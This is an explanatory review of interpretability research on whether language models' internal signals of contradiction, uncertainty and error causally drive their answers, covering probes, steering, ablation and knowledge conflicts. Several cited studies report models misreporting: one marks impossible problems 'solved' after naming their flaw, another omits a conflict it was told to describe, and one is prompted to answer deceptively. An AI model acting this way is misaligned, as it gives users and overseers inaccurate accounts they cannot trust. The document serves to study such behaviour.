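# Do internal representations of contradiction causally shape a language model's final decision?

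## What does it take to show that an internal signal causes a decision?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers have learned to read many things from activations, such as which language the reply will be in, whether a statement is true, and whether two sources disagree. A successful reading shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see how the output changes.

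In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) asked Qwen 0.8B, a small open model, when the first Pokémon game came out. They supplied one document that gave the year as 1996 and another that gave 1989, and the prompt told the model to describe any conflict between the documents before answering. The model answered 1989 and left out the other date. Yet a small set of its units, mostly in the middle layers, responds more strongly when two documents contradict each other than when they agree or when there is only one. This signal alone does not show that the model detected the conflict and failed to report it. Later parts of the network may not use the signal at all, or it may affect which date the model chooses but not whether it mentions both.

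### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning a weight to each earlier token and adding a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, which often includes retrieving stored facts.

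If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component therefore only adds to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the vector at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have written up to that point. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution by writing its negative, but it cannot delete it. This additive structure makes it practical to add something to the stream, or take something out, and let the rest of the computation run.

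In its last step, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix that has one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. In the Pokémon case, at the first position where the two years differ, the model picked the token that continues "1989" over the one that continues "1996". To claim that the trace of disagreement mattered is to claim that it affected logits like these.

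### Reading a signal

Researchers usually look for a direction in activation space along which some property of the input or output varies. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a direction may combine thousands of them. The idea that concepts lie along straight lines is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation in some settings and list a number of counterexamples.

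The standard tool for finding a direction is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and predicts the property if the result is high enough. A simpler method subtracts the average activation over inputs that lack the property from the average over inputs that have it. The usual measure of success for both methods is AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 0.8B, the direction that separates answers taken from one document from answers taken from the other reaches an AUROC of 0.994 on questions it was not fitted on.

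Scores like that are common, but they can be misleading. A flexible probe can learn a pattern from noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing each one with the same probe trained on random labels. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property, such as the length of the input or a particular word.

Probes need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

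h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero, and the sum is only approximate. The usual training objective, given in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. Researchers then guess a name for a feature, such as "unfamiliar person", from the texts on which it is active.

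### Changing a signal

Three interventions do most of the work in this literature. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes a feature, direction or component from the computation. For a direction v, it subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

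h → h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

For an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts that feature's own contribution, f times d. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run. If S is the part of the network under study, x the current input and x′ a different one, then

h_S(x) → h_S(x′)

and the model carries on with x from there. The usual yardstick is the change in the difference between two logits, say those for the two competing answers.

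*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) examines what determines the language of a model's reply. It identifies a direction in Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese sentences. The model normally produced almost no Chinese on the English prompts. Steering along this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, whereas a random vector of equal length raised it only to 0.027. The random vector is an essential control because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the language direction. It therefore disturbs the model by the same amount without carrying the same content.

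Ablation gave a more qualified result. Srivastav removed the language component's departure from the average activation rather than setting the component to zero, which can itself put the model in an unusual state. On prompts that the model normally answered in Chinese, the Chinese share was 0.890 before ablation. Removing the component in early and middle layers changed this little, but removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 0.176. Srivastav takes the drop as evidence that the model falls back on English, but does not claim that the model needs this one direction to write Chinese.

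### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

Those results bear on three different claims, which informal talk of what a model "knows" tends to run together.

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. The evidence for this is the probe's accuracy on new inputs, with the controls for noise and confounds described above. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property, since activations may well hold information from earlier processing that has no effect on later computation.

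A signal is sufficient if changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. Steering and patching test this. The output should change in the way the signal's content predicts, and much more than it does under a random vector of equal size. The model must also still function. When Srivastav steered hard towards Chinese on 200 school science questions, every reply contained Chinese but none contained a valid answer.

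A signal is necessary if the output depends on it. To test this, researchers ablate the signal or patch in its value from an input that lacks the property, then compare the effect with that of removing random components of matched size. A large effect is much more informative than no effect, because a model may carry the same information along several routes. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against treating an unchanged output as proof that the model doesn't use the signal. Che and Li (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They disturb the model at an early point, so that both the signal and the behaviour change, and then restore only the signal at a later point. If the behaviour returns, the effect of the disturbance was passing through the signal.

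Some papers use "sufficient" in a stricter sense. Barez and colleagues score a component as sufficient when it reproduces the behaviour with everything outside it replaced by reference values. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, shows how much sufficiency in this sense can differ from necessity. Removing one or two attention heads from a Gemma model reversed its behaviour on questions about spatial direction, but in every model tested, a group of heads scored zero for sufficiency unless it included nearly every head. The weaker sense is the relevant one when asking whether a conflict signal shapes a decision, because nobody expects such a signal to answer the question alone.

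A good probe can mislead about which features drive a model's decision. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively to factual statements. They ranked SAE features twice, once by how closely they align with an established truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Longer lists shared more features. Ablating a set of 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating a set of 54 flipped 27%. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features.

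Even the 27% needs closer examination, because a flip rate alone would not reveal a label override. This is an intervention that pushes the model towards one answer word without changing how it judges the case. In a sample of 800 statements, the 16-feature ablation turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times, and the answers became no more accurate. That pattern is compatible with a label override.

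### A toy model with two coordinates

The logic is easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Let the internal state have two coordinates. The first, c, is +1 when the supplied documents conflict and −1 when they agree. The second, a, holds the answer the model is about to give: +1 for "the documents disagree" and −1 for a plain date. Suppose that c and a have the same sign on 90% of inputs. The model reports a disagreement when its output score is above zero, and the score is

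score = 2a

A probe that reads only c now predicts the output with 90% accuracy and, if both answers are equally common, an AUROC of 0.90. The probe works because c and a are correlated in the data. But steering c by any amount leaves the output score unchanged, because the output weight on c is zero.

The same reasoning holds approximately in real models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the step from activations to logits as nearly linear, so adding a vector changes the logits by roughly that vector multiplied by the output weights. Steering works if this changes the logits of the relevant answer tokens; otherwise, it may have no effect even when the model represents the concept.

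Even in this simple case, if an earlier layer had already computed a from c, then c would have determined the answer, but an edit made after that step would still have no effect. A null result therefore applies only to the place where the researcher made the edit. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped predictions, although probes could recover little about the count there.

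Now give c a small weight of its own:

score = 2a + 0.2c

| Case | c | a | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents agree | −1 | −1 | −2.2 | a date |
| Same, with c set to its normal conflict value | +1 | −1 | −1.8 | a date |
| Same, with c pushed to 12 | +12 | −1 | +0.4 | "the documents disagree" |
| Documents conflict | +1 | +1 | +2.2 | "the documents disagree" |
| Same, with c removed | 0 | +1 | +2.0 | "the documents disagree" |

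Within its normal range, c never changes the answer. Moving it from "agree" to "conflict" shifts the score by 0.4, and removing it shifts the score by 0.2. But a push of 13 units, 6.5 times the full normal range, flips the answer. A researcher who reported only that experiment could claim that the conflict signal controls disclosure.

The random-vector control does not catch this mistake. Suppose the toy model has a thousand coordinates, and only a and c affect the score. A random vector of length 13 will typically move the score by about 0.8, which is almost never enough to flip the answer, while the push along c moves it by 2.6. So c easily passes the control. But the control shows only that c matters more than a random direction, not that the model ever moves that far along c.

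Testing the signal at its natural values catches the mistake. Che and Li take two matched inputs, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. They copy the signal's value from the first into the second and measure what fraction of the natural difference in output this reproduces. In the toy model, the output naturally differs by 4.4, from −2.2 to +2.2, and copying c reproduces 0.4 of that, or 9%. This percentage describes c's role far better than the flipped answer does.

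Real steering vectors can be just as oversized. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined two successful ones, one that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and one that made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change the model itself makes when it takes up the task. When scaled down to the size of the model's own change, they did very little. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it occurs outside toy examples.

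The effects of small interventions can also be hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth of a statement perfectly, but steering along the readout's direction by up to 8.6% of the residual stream's median length had no systematic effect. The model gave no truthful answers in those trials before steering, so the experiment could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

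Shih and colleagues also provide one of the clearest positive cases. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they altered the internal representation of a written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they swapped the next move for a different one, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only made a particular answer more likely. A representation is causally used if changing it changes the output in the way its content predicts, as happened here.

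### Conflict, uncertainty and error

What the content predicts depends on what the signal is about, and researchers have looked for three kinds that are easy to confuse.

A conflict signal is activity that distinguishes inputs with incompatible content from matched inputs without it. The conflict may be between two statements, two documents, a document and the model's stored knowledge, or two instructions. How the model should respond depends on the task. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office, followed by a question about who holds it today. Answering with that name is faithful to the passage, while a newer name may be correct but isn't supported by the passage. An experimenter therefore has to specify in advance what a model that used the signal would do, such as follow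 the more recent source or mention both. If an edit makes a model add "the documents disagree" to every reply, even when the documents agree, it has not made the model respond to conflict.

Uncertainty concerns an answer the model has not yet given, and it can arise without any contradiction. For example, a model can lack the information to answer a question about an obscure footballer. The decision at stake is usually whether to abstain, either by declining to answer or by choosing an offered "no answer" option. Here too, the size of the intervention matters. Che and Li found that a feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B-IT strongly drives abstention under a large intervention but barely affects it within the feature's natural range.

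Error signals concern work the model has already done, such as a wrong step in a written calculation. A model that used such a signal would go back and revise the step. Probes can often distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but whether models use that information is still contested, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical language models.

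Conflict, uncertainty and error can all be present at once. The Pokémon prompt contains a conflict, the model may have been uncertain about the year, and it made an error when it wrote "1989". A probe trained to detect wrong answers may instead detect how hard the question was, and a probe for conflict may detect the uncertainty that conflict produces. To separate the three, an experimenter needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and match in the others. For example, the experimenter could compare two documents that contradict each other about a date the model knows well with two that agree on it.

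## Does a model represent logical contradiction, and does steering that signal improve its judgement?

Logical contradiction is the easiest kind of conflict to study in a controlled experiment, because the experimenter can put both statements in the prompt and prove that they cannot both be true. A conflict between a text and a model's stored knowledge is harder to control because it depends on what the model learned in training. This section begins with models' behaviour, because steering has no errors to correct if a model already rejects every contradiction.

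### How often models notice

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of if-then rules about meaningless symbols. Each prompt stated that X₀ is true, that X₀ implies X₁, that X₁ implies X₂ and so on, then asked whether the last symbol is true. All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without writing out their reasoning, were right every time, even on chains of 128 steps. The researchers then added a line to a five-step chain stating that X₂ is false, although the other premises imply that it is true. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer, and the seventh, Mistral Small 24B, gave it once in 320 trials. The other nine models, which are reasoning models and write out their working, scored between 7.5%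 and 72.5%.

A score of zero shows that a model never answered "Indeterminate", but not whether it represented the contradiction internally. The prompt didn't tell the models to give that answer when premises conflict, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. "True" is also a defensible answer, because in classical logic inconsistent premises entail every statement.

Newer and larger models do much better. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 mechanics problems in two versions, one solvable and one made physically impossible by changing a single number or assumption. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Of 14 models, the weakest, Haiku 4.5, rejected 2 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30. The models usually rejected problems for the right reason.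 Excluding gpt-oss-120b, which rejected solvable problems even more often than impossible ones, they named the planted flaw in 275 of 279 rejections. Skill at mechanics alone does not explain how often a model rejected impossible problems. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of a separate set of 25 ordinary problems than Opus 4.8 did (16 versus 19), but it rejected far more of the impossible ones (28 versus 7).

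Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". Fable 5.1, for example, wrote that a gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of a beam problem, discarded the reading and reported a solution. Yang and Wang relied on AI raters to classify these replies and checked the answers numerically. When they replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, three of four retested models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones.

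Models can also report contradictions that don't exist. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) wrote sets of statements that refer to each other in a circle but have exactly one consistent solution. In one example, A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". The solution is that A and B are true and C is false, but a reader who follows the references never reaches a statement that doesn't depend on another. Four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters called such sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matched sets without circular references.

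Bae also measured the models' activations along a direction that separates true from false sums. At the end of the question, the activations leaned towards the right answer in the matched systems, but in the circular ones this reading was no better than chance. A missing truth signal can't fully explain why the models reported a contradiction, because the reading also failed when Bae rewrote the same problems as plain logical formulas, yet the models then wrongly reported a contradiction far less often.

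A model's own answers can contradict one another too. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare every pair in a set, such as which of two items came earlier, and counted the answers that conflicted with the best overall ordering they could find. On 20 items from antiquity, the inconsistency score was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for Llama-3-8B and 84% for DeepSeek-V2-16B. A model that always answered "before", even when the two items were swapped, would score 100%, so very high scores may partly reflect a habit of giving one answer. The same habit appears in the main steering experiment on contradiction.

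### What the activations contain

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested whether a probe could separate coherent from incoherent statements in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Lee used 17 philosophical cases, such as a square circle, the liar sentence and the barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself. Each case had five prompts (the original statement, three rewordings and a similar but coherent control), for a total of 85. The model had to label each prompt coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and got 47 right. It heavily overused "paradox", giving that answer 58 times, including for half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

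Lee trained a separate linear probe at each depth to tell coherent prompts from incoherent ones, using the residual stream at the last token before the answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of prompt, was 0.50 in the input embeddings, which is no better than guessing. It reached 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Two features of the design indicate that the probes detected more than wording. All five prompts from a family stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded training prompt. Lee also trained classifiers on surface features alone, which reached 0.54 using the number of tokens and at most 0.52 using the frequencies of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

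These controls leave a confound because the coherent prompts were exactly the control prompts. Lee's control for "the object is entirely red and not red" is "the object is red on one side and not red on the other", which describes an ordinary scene. A probe that detected ordinary scenes, or the kind of qualification that makes a strange claim sensible, could do well without representing contradiction. The incoherent group is also mixed, since it includes the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity that contains no contradiction.

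The model's own answers, reduced to coherent or incoherent, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.67, so the probe distinguished the two better than the model did. Part of that advantage may come from training the probe to weigh both classes equally, while the model was strongly inclined to label items as paradoxes. Lee did not intervene on the model to test whether it used the information.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used one model, which they call an observer, to read text written by another. The observer reads a passage and its continuation, and a linear probe on its activations at the final full stop predicts whether the passage supports the continuation. To test the probe on logic, they built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which an early sentence establishes a fact and the ending may contradict it. For example, a man who has been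 bald for ten years goes for a haircut. The probe scored an F1 of 0.75, and up to 0.84 with the largest observer, Gemma-2-27B. F1 combines the share of flagged endings that are contradictory with the share of contradictory endings that get flagged. If the two kinds of ending are equally common, a detector that flags every story scores 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. The probe scored much higher, 0.97 to 0.99, on news summaries with invented details.

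O'Neill and colleagues steered with such a direction on news summaries, not on the contradictory stories. They took a probe direction from layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and added it once as the model began to write, at strengths from −60 to +60. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported content. At +60, 86% of summaries did. At −60, only 35% did, but 84% were repetitive, compared with under 5% at +60. A repetitive summary has less room for unsupported content. On a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest readings of a similar probe also consistently came from repetitive passages. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it may work largely by making the text more or less repetitive. The result does not show that a model can use the direction to avoid contradictions.

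The best-controlled probing evidence concerns requests that break a formal rule. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, paired valid maths and code prompts with impossible ones, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They removed the main ways in which activations vary among the valid prompts, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. Across 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this single direction separated new impossible prompts from valid ones with a mean AUROC of 0.939, using activations from before the model had generated anything. The models often answered the impossible prompts anyway, for example by giving the cotangent as 0.

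### An apparent repair

When a model represents a contradiction but its answer does not reflect it, an obvious remedy is to amplify the contradiction signal. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, showed that this can seem to work perfectly without improving the model's judgement.

Their test gives a premise and a hypothesis and asks whether the relation is "entailment" or "contradiction". Two rules call for "entailment". If Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice; and if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The other two rules call for "contradiction". One pairs the premise "Alice is married to Bob" with the hypothesis "Alice is married to Alice", and the other pairs "A is next to B" and "B is next to C" with "A is next to C". This last rule is questionable because the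 premises neither imply the hypothesis nor rule it out, since three people in a ring are all next to each other. Many tests of this type have a "neutral" label for such cases, but this one doesn't.

Yuan and Vlachos tested 18 models of up to 9 billion parameters on 65,536 items. Twelve found fewer than 1% of the contradictions. They call this contradiction blindness, but five of the twelve also got fewer than 10% of the entailment items right, so those five were failing at the task as a whole. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two models with high scores on contradictions, found 89% of them but only 5% of the entailments, as it would if it answered "contradiction" almost regardless of the input.

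Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model studied most closely, is the clearest case of one-sided failure. On 16,384 items, it got over 99% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. Its overall accuracy of 70% reflects how common entailments were. Changing the answer words to "Yes" and "No", or to "A" and "B", made no difference.

To build a steering vector, they averaged the model's late-layer activations over successes and over failures and subtracted:

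v = mean(h over successes) − mean(h over failures)

They then scaled v to unit length, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at layer 13 of 16 as the model generated its answer. When they did this only on contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100%. Entailment items were unaffected because they did not add the vector on those items. The same procedure also gave 100% accuracy in versions of Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek.

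But restricting the vector to contradiction items requires knowing the right answer in advance, and a program that always answered "contradiction" would also score 100% on those items. So Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to 500 items from the two entailment rules. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors it wrongly answered "contradiction".

### Why the vector points at a word

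The way the vector was built explains much of this. Suppose that a late-layer activation is roughly

h = m + y·u + r·c

where m is whatever all the items share. The number y is +1 if the model is about to answer "contradiction" and −1 if it is about to answer "entailment", and u is the direction that carries this choice of word. The number r is +1 if the model has worked out the logical relation correctly and −1 if it hasn't, and c is the direction that carries this judgement. A researcher who wants to repair the model's reasoning needs c.

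Take contradiction items only. Every success ends in "contradiction", so y = +1 and r = +1. Every failure ends in "entailment", so y = −1 and r = −1. The difference of means is

v = (m + u + c) − (m − u − c) = 2u + 2c

Because y and r always change together, more data of this kind can't separate u from c. If the model doesn't represent the relation, r doesn't vary, so c cancels and v is exactly 2u, a pure label direction. Even when c exists, u is likely to contribute more to v than c does this close to the output, where the model is about to choose its answer word.

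Balanced pools would solve the problem. If half of the successes and half of the failures ended in each word, u would cancel and leave 2c. Llama made too few errors to build such pools. They require entailment items that it misclassified as contradictions, and it made that mistake on only 2 of the 500 items.

Yuan and Vlachos describe their pools in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the successes are almost all entailment items. In an appendix, both pools consist of contradiction items, and the successes come from prompts that included worked examples. Only the appendix version fits the outcome. If the successes were entailment items, both pools would end in the same word, and the difference between them would not obviously push the model towards "contradiction".

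The effect on the answer follows from the same arithmetic. Let z be the logit for "contradiction" minus the logit for "entailment", so that the model answers "contradiction" when z is above zero. Ignoring the layers after the edit, adding the vector at strength α changes z to

z + αk

where k measures how far v points towards one label and away from the other. This amount is the same for every item. It therefore cannot change which items have higher scores than which others, and the AUROC of z stays exactly where it was. A constant push can correct a misplaced threshold, but it can't teach the model a distinction that its scores don't already contain.

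### Cross-Rule Transfer and its controls

Yuan and Vlachos turned their check into a procedure called Cross-Rule Transfer:

1. Run the unmodified model on several related rules that share the same answer labels, and select those on which it is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the steering vector to every item from those rules, without using the right answer to decide where to apply it.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count how many of the new errors use the label that the vector was meant to promote.
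4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, call the intervention a repair. If it falls and the errors mostly use the promoted label, call it a label override.

The shared labels make this stricter than the usual check for side effects. Testing the same vector on trivia questions would probably show no damage, because the answer to a trivia question is never "contradiction".

The last step draws too strong a conclusion, however. If a model had a genuine contradiction signal that fully controlled its answers, forcing that signal on for a pair of consistent statements should make it answer "contradiction", and it would fail the test. Failing therefore shows that the intervention doesn't improve the model's judgement across the board. It would take other evidence to show that the intervention acts on the answer word rather than on an earlier judgement.

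In the most direct of their four controls, Yuan and Vlachos added a constant to the logit of the target label and left the activations alone. On three other reasoning tests, this gave the same accuracies as the steering vector. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had tuned the constant to imitate the vector, and on all three tests the vector just switched Llama from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". A related experiment, in which Llama wrote a short chain of reasoning before its label, is more convincing. Steering only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradiction items, while steering only at the label token corrected all of them. If steering repaired the reasoning, it should have had some effect when applied during the reasoning.

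The shuffle control randomly reassigned which examples counted as successes. The resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction", while random vectors of the same size had no effect. Random reassignment should leave almost no difference between the two groups' average activations. But scaling the vector to a fixed length makes even a tiny difference large enough to steer at full strength, and that difference tends to lie along the direction in which the activations vary most, which here corresponds to the label.

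For the third control, they mapped Llama's vector into Qwen-3.5-9B with a linear transformation, and accuracy on the target items rose from 6.2% to 96.6%. They interpret this as evidence that the two models arrange their answer labels in similar ways. A shared representation of contradiction would explain the result equally well, so it adds little support for their interpretation. Steering Llama at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63% to 79% and made 3,465 correct answers wrong, which is consistent with the idea that the vector works best close to the output. The most direct test would measure the angle between the vector and the output weights of the two labels, which they leave for future work.

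Qwen doesn't provide a second demonstration of the collapse because its accuracy on the entailment rules was only 45.2% before steering, far below the 95% threshold for applying Cross-Rule Transfer. Qwen's own steering vector pushed it towards "entailment" and raised its accuracy on those rules to 74.2%. The authors include this result only as a sign that the vectors follow labels.

The logit experiment also suggests that Llama's scores partly distinguished contradictions from entailments. Adding the constant to every item in the full set corrected all 4,957 contradictions and made 5,196 other answers wrong, a small net loss, but more than half of the 11,427 entailment items stayed correct. Because the constant was the same for every item, the scores must already have been somewhat closer to "contradiction" on the contradiction items. This difference may reflect the logic, or only a surface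 feature such as the same name appearing twice in "Alice is married to Alice".

The dose experiment should show how well Llama distinguished contradictions from entailments, but Yuan and Vlachos report it inconsistently. In the text, they state that no strength restores contradiction detection without destroying performance on entailments. But their table for unrestricted steering lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5. If that table covers both kinds of item, weaker steering would have separated them perfectly, and Llama's only fault was a misplaced threshold. In an appendix, they describe the same results as covering contradiction items, in which case any push towards the word would produce them. The fall to 40.4% is solid evidence about a strength of 1.5, but it doesn't settle what happens at lower strengths.

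### What a positive steering result proves

A similar result from Du and Hu's experiment on impossible maths and code can support a more favourable reading. They added their direction to the activations of four models, and subtracted it, at four strengths. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat valid prompts as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible prompts that it had previously questioned. On maths and code, the largest effects exceeded those of random directions by 33 to 52 percentage points. The models wrote free text instead of choosing between two fixed labels, so the effects are less likely to come from a push towards a single word.

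This result fails the standard of Cross-Rule Transfer because the vector damaged answers to prompts that the model could handle. It still supports the claim that the direction has a causal role, since forcing on a signal that means "this has no answer" should have that effect. The experiment can't show whether steering changed the model's judgement of the prompt or only made it more likely to write that something is undefined. The strength of the steering is another reason for caution. On valid code prompts, Mistral changed its behaviour 2.1% of the time at each of the two lowest doses, 12.5% at the third and 35.4% at the highest, which was eight times the lowest. Du and Hu also relied mainly on a language model to label the outputs.

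One way to test whether a vector affects the model's judgement or just its wording is to keep the vector and change the labels. For example, a vector built with "contradiction" as the target word could be tested with instructions to write "B" for a contradiction, and then with instructions to write "A". If it raises the score for the correct answer both times, it is acting on something closer to the judgement. If it keeps promoting the word "contradiction", it is overriding the label. Yuan and Vlachos suggest swapped labels as one possible way to build a cleaner vector, but give no results for a vector built that way.

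Even a vector that passes such a test in short prompts may behave differently in other contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts, from the token just before the answer, whether the model will answer "yes" to a factual question. With no earlier conversation in the prompt, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. They then replayed a conversation in which the model had played along with claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. After that conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras.

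A simple label override could not cause this reversal, because in the formula above, a vector that points at a word raises that word's score whatever came earlier in the prompt. Later layers must have processed the altered activation differently after the conversation, so the direction had no fixed meaning that a researcher could have determined from short prompts. The reversal did not occur in another long conversation, about whether the model was conscious, where the same kind of steering had roughly the same effect as in an empty prompt.

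## When supplied text contradicts stored knowledge, what decides which one the model follows?

In the previous section, both contradictory statements were in the prompt. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. For example, a prompt can state that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital. An intra-memory conflict occurs when the training data contained incompatible claims about one subject, such as two different universities for the same person. An ordinary question, with no misleading text, can then produce either answer.

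A model that made good use of a conflict signal would sometimes follow the supplied text and sometimes its stored knowledge. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, point out that a prompt reporting the 2026 World Cup final should override a model's outdated memory of who the champions are, but false text planted in a prompt should not override what the model knows.

### The same disagreement can end either way

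Published rates of how often models follow the text over stored knowledge vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one, which swapped a name in an existing passage, models kept the stored answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support a false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models gave the stored answer more often, partly because they had stored more answers. Most of the smaller models could not name a single book's author even without misleading text. In 17 of the 31 models, stored answers were more common for countries that people write about often, but how often people write about a country made no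 difference in Qwen3-32B. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made stored answers 12.7 percentage points less common in Qwen3 and 20.9 points more common in Ministral-3 Instruct.

Some changes shifted the outcome without changing the disagreement. Rewording the question changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the text from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral models. A signal that depended only on whether the sources disagree could not produce these shifts by itself.

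*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that frontier models also follow the text more often than not on all but one of its datasets. GPT and Claude kept their stored answers most often. Every model was more likely to keep its stored answer when its reply pointed out the conflict. Noticing the conflict may help a model keep its stored answer, but a model that is going to contradict the text anyway also has more reason to mention the conflict.

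### Two signals from one set of prompts

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They first asked each question without a passage to find the model's stored answer. They then built two prompts per question, one with a passage supporting the stored answer and one with a passage supporting a different answer. They tested whether a simple probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the activations at the last token, before the model had written anything.

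In the early layers, the probe did no better than guessing. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14 of 32. Llama2-7B showed the same trend.

A second probe used only the prompts with a contradicting passage and predicted which answer the model would give. It improved until layer 16, slightly later than the first probe did. From about layer 20, the activations were also more skewed when the model was going to follow the passage, with more of their size in a few coordinates. The effect on the logits comes later still. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) found in three models that false text lowers the correct answer's logit most in the last fifth of the layers.

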